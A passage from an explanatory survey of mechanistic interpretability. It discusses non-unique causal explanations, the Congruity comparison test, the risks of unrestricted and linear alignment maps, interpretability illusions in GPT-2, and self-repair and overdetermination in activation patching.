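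The error shows on the input 1, 0, where the candidate reads Y1 from X2 and predicts 0, but the system outputs 1. Explicitly restricting the candidate to equal inputs would prevent false predictions, but the candidate would still be wrong about the cause on those inputs. Researchers usually want to know the mechanism partly so that they can predict what happens on untested inputs.

Overwriting one input at a time would show which input affects the output. Copying X1 from the 1, 1 run into the 0, 0 run changes the output, and copying X2 does not. This works because the two inputs have separate locations. In a set of test sentences, two facts about a word, such as being the subject and coming first, may always coincide, and the researcher may not know where the model stores either of them. The safest remedy is then to write sentences in which only one of the two facts is true of a word.

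### Accepting or reducing the number

One response is to accept that a network can have several explanations. Méloux and colleagues say that explanations used to predict or control a network may not need to be unique, but that non-uniqueness is a problem if they are supposed to provide understanding (see the later discussion of realism).

The choice between candidates can matter even for controlling the network. In the made-up network, both candidates predict every output. But suppose an engineer wants the network to output 0 for the input (1, 0) while still outputting 1 for (0, 1). Under candidate 2, the engineer can do this by holding h1 at 0. Candidate 1 offers no way to do it, because its intermediate variables don't distinguish the two inputs.

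Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but simplicity can be measured in more than one way. We can delete h3 and g2 from the made-up network without changing any answer. The remaining network fits candidate 2, so candidate 2 is simpler if we count the units an explanation needs. If we count logical operations instead, candidate 1 is simpler, because it uses three gates while candidate 2 uses three gates and two negations.

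A third option is to demand more of an explanation than a perfect IIA. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter versions of causal abstraction, or validation by several complementary criteria. If we required every unit whose activation varies to correspond to something in the algorithm, both XOR candidates would fail on the made-up network, and only the fuller description that includes both layers would pass. But in a large network, an explanation that met this requirement might be nearly as complicated as the network itself.

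Méloux and colleagues also allow that a unique explanation may be unattainable, as in sciences where several valid theories coexist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that the fit between an explanation and a model is well defined. But even a well-defined fit wouldn't guarantee uniqueness, since two explanations can fit a model equally well.

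### Comparing networks without naming an algorithm

If one network has many explanations and one explanation has many possible networks, comparing a single explanation of each network reveals little. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare whole families instead. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test, Congruity, estimates whether two networks share an interpretation without anyone having to state it:

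1. In each network, find components that don't affect its answers on the task.
2. Alter those components to produce variants, which should share the original's interpretation.
3. Run the networks on the same inputs and measure how closely a linear map can turn one network's internal activations into another's.
4. Check whether the first network is closer to its own variant than to the second network, then do the same starting from the second network.
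5. Repeat with new variants. Let p1 and p2 be the shares of trials in which the first and the second network, respectively, were closer to their own variants.

Congruity is 1 − |p1 + p2 − 1|. If the two networks have different interpretations, each should always be closer to its own variant, so p1 and p2 should both be 1 and congruity should be 0. If they share an interpretation, the variants should have no advantage, so p1 and p2 should both be one half and congruity should be 1. But congruity is also 1 when p1 is 1 and p2 is 0, so the formula can't distinguish that very lopsided result from an even split.

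Sun and Toneva tried the test on models whose algorithms they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list first and two that look for repeated numbers. For each algorithm they produced 100 transformers of various sizes, all trained to preserve it. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so their answers revealed little about which algorithm they used. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm and low between models with different ones. It averaged 0.43 within the group of four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between that group and the other two, so it also reflected the similarity among the sorting algorithms.

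Earlier studies of indirect object identification had found that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit for the task, while Pythia models of all sizes use another. Sun and Toneva next made ten variants of each model by altering attention heads outside its circuit, and compared activations on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Sun and Toneva could not explain why two pairs across the families scored higher than expected.

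This agrees with the earlier circuit studies, but models in one family also share an architecture and training data, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. The experiment with planted algorithms is better evidence because its models varied in size within each algorithm. Absolute scores are also hard to interpret. When Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction with the task of naming a word's part of speech, congruity was already 0.48 over all tokens. The significant increase for full stops and closing brackets, which depend mostly on grammar, was the informative result.

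A high congruity score might show that two networks solve hierarchical equality in the same way, but it doesn't show which algorithm they share. A researcher would still need interchange interventions to find out whether either network computes B1.

Sun and Toneva argue that any such comparison has to fix a level of abstraction, by which they mean a choice of variables. Otherwise, we could describe every network as a single step from input to output, and any two networks with the same behaviour would share an interpretation. The sixteen-row lookup table would then count as equivalent to the XNOR circuit. Sun and Toneva also prove that any two networks with the same behaviour are both valid abstractions of a third network, which runs the two side by side and averages their outputs.

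They conclude that a meaningful comparison requires accepting some non-uniqueness, since a network has a different interpretation at each level. In their test, the level depends on which alterations the researcher treats as harmless in step 2. Altering only idle attention heads keeps the comparison close to the details of the circuit. If the researcher also accepts changes inside the circuit that preserve, say, B1 and B2, the comparison becomes coarser, and more networks count as doing the same thing.

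## Unrestricted alignment maps: a proof and tests on untrained networks

Whether a network passes the test for a candidate algorithm depends partly on the alignment map. The sixteen-row lookup table passed once we relabelled its rows, and with other labels it passed for a rival circuit. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the alignment map may be any one-to-one function, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. They also trained flexible maps of this kind and got high scores even on networks with random weights.

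### The theorem and its assumptions

As in DAS, the alignment map turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers of the same length and assigns some of them to each variable. The intervention then swaps these numbers rather than the original activations. The theorem allows the map to be any invertible function, whereas DAS allows only rotations. The theorem covers only swaps that use values from runs on real inputs, as in an ordinary interchange intervention.

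The proof rests on five assumptions:

1. Countable inputs: someone could in principle list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of text, because each text is a finite string from a finite vocabulary, and of digital images.
2. No lost information: two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random initial weights has this property with probability 1, if its activations have unlimited precision.
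3. Reachable outputs: for every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the rest of the network prefer that answer to all others. A language model may have a few tokens that it can never rank first, but this seems to be rare in practice.
4. Matching order: the network has enough layers and units to give each variable its own unit, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
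5. Correct answers: the network solves the task on every input.

None of these assumptions concerns how the network arrives at its answers.

### How the proof works

Hierarchical equality on four-bit inputs illustrates the construction. Suppose a layer has a different state for each of the sixteen inputs. We number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading them as binary numbers, so 1, 0, 1, 1 is 11 and 1, 1, 0, 1 is 13. The alignment map rewrites the state for input n as the pair (n, n). It assigns the first number to B1 and leaves the second unassigned. Each number identifies the whole input, so the first is enough to compute B1.

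With input 11 as the base and input 13 as the source, a swap of B1 goes as follows:

1. The base becomes (11, 11) and the source becomes (13, 13).
2. Copying the first number into the base gives (13, 11).
3. No input produces this pair, so we can choose which unused state of the layer it translates back into.
4. Input 13 has B1 = 1 and input 11 has B2 = 1, so the algorithm answers "yes". We choose a state from which the later layers also answer "yes".

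We can treat all 240 of these mixed pairs the same way. Only the sixteen pairs of equal numbers already have a fixed translation, and for those the network gives the right answer by assumption. The IIA is therefore 100%.

With infinitely many inputs, the map needs infinitely many unused states. The third assumption supplies one state for each answer, and any state close enough to that one gives the same answer, so it can be used too. There are uncountably many such states but only countably many swaps that need one, so the map never runs out. If the algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer. Real computers store activations with finite precision, so this argument doesn't strictly apply to them, but a wide layer still has vastly more states than an experiment would use.

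The construction also shows that the algorithm is in the map, since we worked out the algorithm's answer ourselves in step 4 and built it in. The map is in effect a lookup table with 240 entries, and the network contributes only a record of the input and the ability to output "yes" or "no". To make the regrouped circuit pass, we would only have to change the entries.

An algorithm can still fail the unrestricted test if the network discards information that the algorithm needs. In the network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) produce the same activations in every hidden layer. The regrouped circuit compares the first and third values, which match in the first input and differ in the second. If we use the two inputs in turn as sources for the base (0, 0, 0, 0), the circuit predicts "yes" and then "no". But both swaps copy identical activations,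 so the network must give the same answer both times, whatever the alignment map. Transformers seem to discard very little information, so for them the unrestricted test rules out almost no algorithms.

### Three kinds of map on hierarchical equality

The proof shows that a perfect map exists but not that it can be found, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, and a search assigns whole units to variables, adding one unit at a time. The linear map is the kind that DAS learns. The non-linear map is a neural network in which every step can be reversed exactly, and more or wider layers make it more flexible.

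The networks had three layers of 16 units and solved hierarchical equality with over 99% accuracy. Each object was a list of four numbers. The team tested three candidate algorithms: one that computes both equality relations, one that computes only the first, and one that copies the first object and computes everything else in the final step.

With linear maps, the IIA for the two algorithms that compute equalities fell substantially in the third layer, presumably because the network had merged the two relations by then. With a ten-layer non-linear map, the IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, so a researcher who used only that map would have no evidence of where the network holds the relations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes in formal terms that, in general, an exact match under interventions doesn't determine where in the network each variable is.

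The team then applied the maps to the first layer of untrained networks with random weights. The most flexible map reached an IIA of more than 80%. As training progressed, simpler maps reached higher scores too.

The third algorithm was an exception, with IIA near 50% for all three kinds of map, even though the theorem covers it. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map, because further experiments suggested that the layers do retain the first object. That is plausible, since this algorithm demands more of the map. Swapping B1 requires carrying over only a single yes or no, while swapping the first object requires carrying over four numbers from the source and comparing them with the second object in the base, and the network has never processed those two objects together. So the experiments don't show that every algorithm will pass with a map of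 practical size.

### Models that cannot do the task

The second set of experiments used indirect object identification and four Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical prompt was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name. Replacing the variable's value with the value from a prompt where the giver is in the other position should therefore change the answer to the other name in the base prompt.

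Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a non-linear map in the middle layer, all four reached an IIA of 100% before any training. After full training, the map could still align the 31-million- and 70-million-parameter models with the algorithm, though less accurately than when their weights were random. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models saturate late in training and that their internal states crowd into a few directions, which would make the information harder for the map to extract.

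These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They are possible because the construction above requires the network to answer correctly only when base and source are the same input. Every other swap produces a mixed pair that the map can translate freely. A network that is wrong on nearly every ordinary prompt can therefore still give the right answer after nearly every swap. If the IIA is well above the network's own accuracy on the task, the map is probably doing some of the computation.

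The team also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to learn the task at about step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA from the start of training onward. A four-layer map did almost as well but dipped at step 1,000, possibly because the model was then relying on word frequency and largely ignoring context. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

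### What the learned maps had learned

The theorem doesn't show that the map can be learned from a limited number of examples, or that a learned map will work on new ones. The map in the proof depends on complete knowledge of the network's states, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. Overfitting alone doesn't explain the experimental results, however, because the team measured IIA on test examples it had not used for training, and the learned maps still worked.

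A good score on held-out examples is nevertheless weak evidence that a model implements the algorithm. A model with random weights has no algorithm for identifying indirect objects, so the generalisation in that case must have come from the map. The map is itself a neural network trained to produce the algorithm's answers, so it can learn a rule that extends to similar examples.

On a harder split, where the training and test prompts had no names in common, the map failed to generalise and the IIA on the test prompts was low. The map had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than the abstract order of giver and receiver. This control is easy to run, and it tests the candidate algorithm itself, because an algorithm that tracks order should work for any name. A later section discusses whether a confirmed variable helps to predict behaviour on new kinds of input.

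Geiger and colleagues see a benefit in the theorem, which shows how to control the network through the algorithm's concepts, such as "same shape", and how to change one variable while leaving the others as they were. On an interventionist view, a good causal explanation offers this kind of control. Having it for every network that solves the task could count as a finding about successful networks, not a defect in the test. But in the construction above, using the control requires first working out the algorithm's answer and then choosing a state that produces it, and we could control the lookup table in the same way.

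They also say that Sutter and colleagues found suitable maps strikingly hard to identify. This fits the results for the algorithm that copies the first object, but not the nearly perfect scores on indirect object identification, so we can't rely on maps being hard to learn to make the test informative.

### Is information stored linearly?

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. This blocks the construction in the proof, because a linear map can't translate each mixed pair separately. Whether the restriction is justified depends on whether networks encode information in linear subspaces of activation space (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents), an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis.

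A good deal of evidence supports the hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear methods to find causal variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness, syntax and the state of a board game. There is also reason to expect such variables, because a unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs and can therefore read a linearly stored variable in one step. Neuroscientists use a similar heuristic when they treat information that a linear decoder can recover from the brain as available to other regions. But the listed studies all assumed linearity in their search, so although they show that linearly stored variables are common, they don't show that other kinds are rare.

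The evidence against the hypothesis is harder to assess. Small recurrent networks can store a symbol's position in the size of a vector. In 2021, Jennifer White and colleagues found that non-linear probes recovered sentence structure from language models better than linear probes with the same number of parameters. A GPT model trained on the game Othello appeared to represent the board non-linearly, but researchers later found the board state with linear methods.

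Other apparent counterexamples depend on what "linear" means. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Sutter and colleagues cite both as evidence of non-linear encoding, while Geiger and colleagues describe circular features as linear but irreducibly multi-dimensional. The latter description is more useful for interchange interventions because a circle lies in a plane, so an intervention can swap Monday for Friday by using a rotation that assigns both dimensions of the plane to one variable. A variable that no rotation can isolate, like the two variables stored in a single activation in an earlier example, is a much more serious problem.

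The results from the 410-million-parameter Pythia model seem to support linear maps, since only their IIA roughly tracked whether the model could do the task. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Even linear maps sometimes had an IIA above the model's accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. The team calls the choice between linear and unrestricted maps the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who uses only linear maps may miss variables that the network uses, but almost any variable can pass the test if the maps are unrestricted.

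### Linear maps can also supply a missing connection

Restricting alignment maps to linear ones does not prevent false variables, as Sutter and colleagues showed in the *Parasite Features* experiments on gender and addition described earlier. A calculation with two coordinates shows how a linear map can create one. Let d be −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and let s control the verb, which is singular when s is negative and plural when it is positive. All the subjects are singular, so s is always −0.8 and doesn't depend on d. The alignment map rewrites the state as (d, s − d), which is linear and easy to reverse.

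| | d | s | Rewritten state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine base | −1 | −0.8 | (−1, 0.2) |
| Feminine source | 1 | −0.8 | (1, −1.8) |
| Base after swapping the first number | 1 | 1.2 | (1, 0.2) |

The swap makes the verb plural because the map, not the network, connects gender with number by subtracting d from s.

Their proof that such maps exist requires the two groups of inputs to be far apart compared with the variation within each group. If d varied from −1.1 to −0.9 among masculine subjects, a swap between two of them would change s by at most 0.2, and the verb would stay singular. A swap between the groups would change s by about 2. If the groups were closer together or more spread out, there might be no single scale that works for both kinds of swap. Networks often meet the proof's condition because they separate inputs into tight groups.

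Further tests strengthen the case against the addition result. The same kind of map could use the presence of a carry to change a sum by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would do. Another map made a review's apparent sentiment depend on whether it was about food or entertainment. However, in the ablation test, removing random pairs of dimensions left Llama with an average accuracy of 99.12%, compared with 98.8% after removing the pair that supposedly held the carry, so that pair may matter slightly.

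A tighter restriction would forbid the map from lengthening any vector. Sun and Toneva similarly define a network's representation using only linear maps with this property. If both an alignment map and its inverse had to meet this condition, only rotations and reflections would remain, which would exclude the map in the table. But rotations can also make spurious connections, under stricter conditions. Requiring a linear map, even a rotation, therefore makes a false positive less likely but doesn't rule it out.

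### Weighing accuracy against complexity

A researcher could measure how complex a map has to be before the algorithm passes, instead of choosing one kind of map. For the 410-million-parameter model, the required complexity fell during training from four or eight non-linear layers to one layer, or a nearly linear map. If a simple map is enough, the map can do less of the computation, so the network must be doing more of it.

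Researchers had a similar argument about probes, because a powerful enough probe can compute a variable that the network never computed. The theorem shows that interventions have the same problem if the later layers can produce every answer. Unrestricted maps remove much of the advantage that swaps were supposed to have over probes, which was to show what a network actually uses.

Sutter and colleagues list several remedies from the earlier debate:

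- John Hewitt and Percy Liang controlled for how much a probe could simply memorise.
- Tiago Pimentel and others reported the whole trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity.
- Elena Voita and Ivan Titov used description length, which favours probes that allow a compact description of the labels.
- Collin Burns and others trained probes without labels, so that the probe could not learn the answers from them.

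Aryaman Arora and others have since applied the first of these remedies to interchange interventions, but researchers still don't agree on how to weigh accuracy against complexity. If one algorithm reaches 95% accuracy with a linear map and another reaches 99% with a two-layer map, the scores alone don't determine which algorithm better describes the network.

A map's complexity is also an imperfect measure of whether the map or the network performs the computation. A complexity penalty would count against the right algorithm for the network that packs B1 and B2 into one activation. In the gender example, the penalty would miss a false variable, because a single subtraction is enough to create it.

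### Using an untrained network as a control

The most direct control is to repeat the whole search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the score is just as high, the original result is not evidence that training produced the variable. The eight-layer map fails this control on indirect object identification, since it scored as well before training as after. The linear map passes it for the 410-million-parameter model, because its score was high only after training.

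The control has to use the same map, layer and number of dimensions. DAS had some success on untrained networks only when the hidden layer was very large, so a baseline from a narrow layer is weak evidence about a wide one.

However, an untrained transformer is not a neutral baseline. It keeps its inputs distinct, as a flexible map requires, while training can make some information harder to recover. This may be why the small Pythia models scored lower after training than before it. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one would give these models a negative result, which has no obvious interpretation.

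A trained network can also score higher than its untrained copy without using the variable. Training on general text might give a model a clear direction for grammatical gender and another for verb number, and the map in the table would then work much better than it did on random weights. This result would pass the control, which can show that a result depends on what the network learned, but the researcher would still have to establish that the network itself connects the variable to the answer.

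## When the intervention misleads

In the gender example, the alignment map supplied a connection that the network lacked. An ordinary swap, without any stretching or subtraction, can also supply a missing connection if the researcher swaps only one direction of a state. The opposite mistake is also possible, because swapping a variable that the network uses may change nothing.

### Two unrelated directions

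Suppose part of a network's state consists of two numbers, (d, m). d is 1 or −1 depending on the variable of interest, but later layers ignore it. m sets the output, but it is 0 on every input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call a direction like d causally disconnected and one like m dormant.

We take an input with d = −1 as the base and one with d = 1 as the source, and swap the direction halfway between the two axes, v = (1, 1)/√2:

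1. The base state (−1, 0) has the coordinate −1/√2 along v, and the source state (1, 0) has 1/√2.
2. The difference is √2, so the swap adds √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the base state.
3. The new state is (0, 1).

After this swap, m is 1 and the output changes, although the network never used d. Swapping d alone gives (1, 0), swapping m alone leaves (−1, 0), and swapping both gives (1, 0). In all three cases m stays at 0, so the output doesn't change. The direction d encodes the variable and m can change the output, but the first swap makes them look like a single state that does both. This false result undermines the requirement that a swap affect the output.

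We can expose the problem here by swapping the whole state, or by swapping only the part of v that later layers can read. Neither swap changes the output.

### The illusion in GPT-2

The hidden layer of an MLP is a likely place for such pairs of directions. In GPT-2 small, this layer has 3,072 units, and the MLP maps their activations to 768 numbers, which it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer therefore have no effect on later computation.

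Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in indirect object identification. The S-Inhibition Heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and the Name Movers read this in later layers. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but earlier circuit analysis had found that it contributes little. They used DAS to learn one direction in this MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name this removed. A score of 100% means that on average no preference remains, and a score above 100% means that on average the model prefers the wrong name.

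| What they swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction behaves like v. It loses most of its effect when its unread part is removed, and swapping the whole MLP state slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual direction keeps its effect in both checks, although "read" has a looser meaning there, covering only what the three Name Movers use to decide where to attend. The residual direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

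The test sentences had new names and templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result. The effect also doesn't require a learned mechanism, because Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL's factual recall. Swapping one direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect vanished when they removed the direction's unread part, and swapping the whole MLP state did almost nothing. They then approximated the weight edits of Meng and colleagues with interventions on a single direction. Without the unread part, these interventions raised the new answer's probability by less than a thousandth of the possible increase. An edit can therefore insert a fact through a dormant direction, which gives a mechanism for the earlier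 warning about such edits.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that natural activations usually vary partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may also contain a component that those layers ignore.

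Wu and colleagues use a small network that Makelov and colleagues had built. It turns a number x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. The third unit obviously carries the signal. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, replacing the third unit's value with its source value changes the output from 1 to 5. But when Wu and colleagues swapped only the part of this unit's direction that affects the output, the output rose to just 1.8, a fifth of the full change. By that standard, the third unit's direction would count as an illusion even though it carries the signal.

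This calculation depends on the length of a vector, however. The part they swapped, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is shorter than 1, and they didn't rescale it. If we rescale it, as swapping a direction requires, the output is 5 again. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would enlarge the shortfall, but here it removes it. Even so, the test can't separate the obvious direction from the supposedly illusory one, (1, 1, 0)/√2, which also keeps its full effect after rescaling. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40%, twice as much as the obvious one. Makelov and colleagues had already called the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer makes the directions trade roles. In a language model, they argued, such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

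The reply's other objections concern the experiments. Swapping the MLP direction made GPT-2 switch names in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find anything. They had routinely seen much higher accuracies, including about 85% for Alpaca on new kinds of input. They also pointed out that the score measures relative changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the score is about 50% although the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three components with this effect could together change the answer. The reply is more convincing on factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a test can show only that some direction produces the source's answer.

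These objections make it less likely that a careful researcher would have reported the MLP direction as the site of the variable. But the table still shows that swapping one direction of the MLP has a clear effect while swapping all of it doesn't.

Later work focuses less on unread directions. Sutter and colleagues treat the illusion as a special case of their parasite features, where the model may use both directions but processes them independently. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list the absence of dormant parallel circuits as one of the assumptions activation patching needs. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions, though they chose the papers by hand and don't claim the sample is representative.

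### When a part does more than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses the swap of the whole state as a general reference. This swap involves no training, so its effect must come from the network and not from a search. A learned direction often has a larger effect, and the example with d and m shows how. Let w be the direction perpendicular to v, (−1, 1)/√2. Swapping along v changes the output by 1. Swapping along w turns (−1, 0) into (0, −1) and changes the output by −1. The two effects add up to 0, which is the effect of swapping the whole state.

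Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state has an opposing effect. The usual training objective for DAS rewards larger effects, so it tends to select parts with this property.

On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, the published DAS scores were typically two to three times those of the whole-state swap. Tanyel and Ayvaz also mapped six small models and found 4,630 sites where the whole-state swap had no significant effect, but DAS produced a significant effect at 4,300 of them. When they trained a direction to match the effect of the whole-state swap instead of maximising its own effect, most of the excess disappeared.

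In one movie review, researchers swapped the layer 10 state of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, at the word "cherished". Swapping only the state's component along a learned direction moved the answer 8.5 times as far as swapping the whole state. Holding the later attention patterns fixed removed 89% of the component's effect, so that swap had worked mainly by changing how much later words attended to "cherished".

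Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the ratio of the learned effect to the whole-state effect, and not treating a learned effect as evidence that the network uses a site where the whole-state swap does nothing. They acknowledge that this check measures only the size of an effect. It flags the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated, because the direction's effect (140.7%) exceeds that of the whole state (123.6%). In the small network above, it misses the supposedly illusory direction, whose effect exactly equals that of the whole state. A whole-state swap can also have no effect at a site that matters only in combination with another, like B1 and B2 in the XNOR circuit. To reduce this risk, Tanyel and Ayvaz also swap each site together with one other region of the same layer and keep the larger effect.

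### States that no input produces

No input puts the example network into the state (0, 1). Training fitted the later layers only to states that inputs produce, so their response to any other state may depend on connections that play no part when the network runs normally.

Swapping part of a state can easily produce a state outside the natural range. Suppose the natural states lie on a circle of radius 1, like the circle on which language models arrange the days of the week. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) found that such departures are common and occur with activation patching, with DAS and with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. The study separates harmless departures, which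 don't affect behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways.

The software library *reward-lens* includes a check based on this distinction. It records a component's activations on ordinary inputs, computes their average μ and covariance Σ, and measures how far a patched activation a lies from them:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

By default, it flags an activation if D exceeds 2. It classifies a flagged activation as harmless if the patch has less than a tenth of the effect of switching inputs, and as pernicious otherwise.

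This is a useful warning, but it can't reliably settle whether a patch is misleading. As written, the formula gives larger values in more dimensions. Ordinary activations that follow a normal distribution in 64 dimensions have a D of about 8, so a cut-off of 2 would flag nearly all of them. The formula can also miss values that no input produces. If a variable is always 1 or −1, equally often, its average is 0, so the formula treats 0 as perfectly typical. Finally, a real variable should have a large effect, so the size of the effect doesn't by itself make a flagged patch pernicious.

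There is still little evidence on whether correcting for unnatural states changes the conclusions. Grant and colleagues proposed a training penalty that keeps interventions closer to natural activations. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), the penalty shrinks departures overall but doesn't target the pernicious ones, so a smaller average distance doesn't establish that a result is sound. That study gives real models extra pathways that have no effect on its benchmark prompts, so its researchers know which interventions have misleadingly activated one. Tanyel and Ayvaz tried another correction, which trains the direction to reproduce the source run's whole output distribution. Most of the false positives remained, with effects at 3,720 of the 4,630 sites where the whole-state swap had none, compared with 4,300 for ordinary DAS.

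Another approach is to choose the parts of a state differently. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) introduces a method for finding subspaces that carry as little information about one another as possible, so that values from different inputs can be combined freely. In our example, the coordinates along v and w are always exact opposites, so each determines the other. In contrast, m never varies, so d carries no information about it. The method would therefore split the state into d and m, neither of which has a misleading effect.

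But natural states don't guarantee a sound conclusion. Sutter and colleagues note that a parasite feature can change a state into one the model normally produces, but for different inputs. Swapping gender, for example, could produce a state that normally follows a plural subject, and a test of naturalness would not detect the problem. Restricting a test to natural states can even hide an error. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* argues that an abstraction can be formally valid on the permitted values while misdescribing the computation, and make wrong predictions when other values occur. In the earlier example of two inputs that were always equal, the wrong cause could be detected only by testing an unequal pair.

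If a single swap puts the network in an unnatural state, this undermines the evidence for the effect demand. If combining values from several sources does so, it threatens the evidence for the interaction demand, because two variables may appear to interact only in a combination that never occurs naturally. The simplest precaution is to find real inputs that produce the same combination of values and check that the network's later states resemble those after the swap. This is easy for the XNOR circuit, since all four combinations of B1 and B2 occur naturally.

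### Components that take over

Wang and colleagues found the opposite problem in 2022. When they disabled all three Name Movers at once, GPT-2 small's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads, which they called Backup Name Movers, began to copy the name instead. A researcher who tested the Name Movers only by disabling them might have concluded that the model didn't use them.

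In 2023, Thomas McGrath and others found self-repair in factual recall and named it the Hydra effect. Makelov and colleagues note that it can produce false negatives, since patching a whole component can fail to reveal its role when a later, normally inactive component compensates. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda reported in 2024 that self-repair in language models is usually incomplete, varies a great deal between prompts, and sometimes overcompensates. The size of an ablation effect is therefore an unreliable measure of how much a component normally contributes, even when the effect isn't zero.

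A network with two components reproduces the problem. The main component computes M = x. The backup computes R = ReLU(x − M), the amount by which M falls short of x. The output is M + R.

| Run | x | M | R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M set to 0, R held at its normal value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting M to 0 can leave the output unchanged even when M alone produces it in a normal run, because later components can compensate for the change. M then appears not to be a mediator. Path patching reveals M's contribution by holding those later components at their normal values.

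Holding R fixed can itself cause false positives because it creates an unnatural combination: with x = 1, no natural run has both M and R at 0. It helps to run the intervention both with R fixed and with R free to respond, and to record later components before and after the intervention to see R's response directly. If M matters only when R is fixed, and R becomes active only when M is disabled, self-repair explains both results.

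### Several sufficient causes

In self-repair, the intervention activates the second cause. A network may also contain two causes that are both active when it runs normally, each sufficient for the output. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Suppose M1 and M2 both carry x, and the output is 1 if M1 + M2 is at least 0.5. When x is 1, setting either component to 0 leaves a sum of 1, so the output doesn't change. Holding the other component at its normal value, which exposed M in the last example, doesn't help here, because that value is enough to keep the output at 1. The output changes only if both components are set to 0.

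Aaron Mueller drew attention to this problem in 2024. Most causal methods in interpretability count something as a cause if the output would have been different without it, and overdetermined causes fail this test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that overdetermination is common in neural networks, which have many redundant pathways, and that it accounts for much of the non-uniqueness in causal explanations. The paper recommends more targeted interventions rather than simpler explanations. When two components are redundant, as in the OR gate earlier, disabling both and then restoring one at a time shows that each is sufficient.

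A signal can also be spread across so many components that no single one is sufficient. Wu and colleagues used DAS to look for the position of the repeated name in GPT-2's layer 8. Swapping this variable succeeded in about 48% of cases when they used the combined output of the layer's attention heads, but never when they used a single head. Heads 6 and 10, which earlier work had singled out, gave a success rate below 20% even together, yet leaving those two out of the full set caused the largest drops. Testing one head at a time would have suggested that layer 8's attention doesn't carry the variable.

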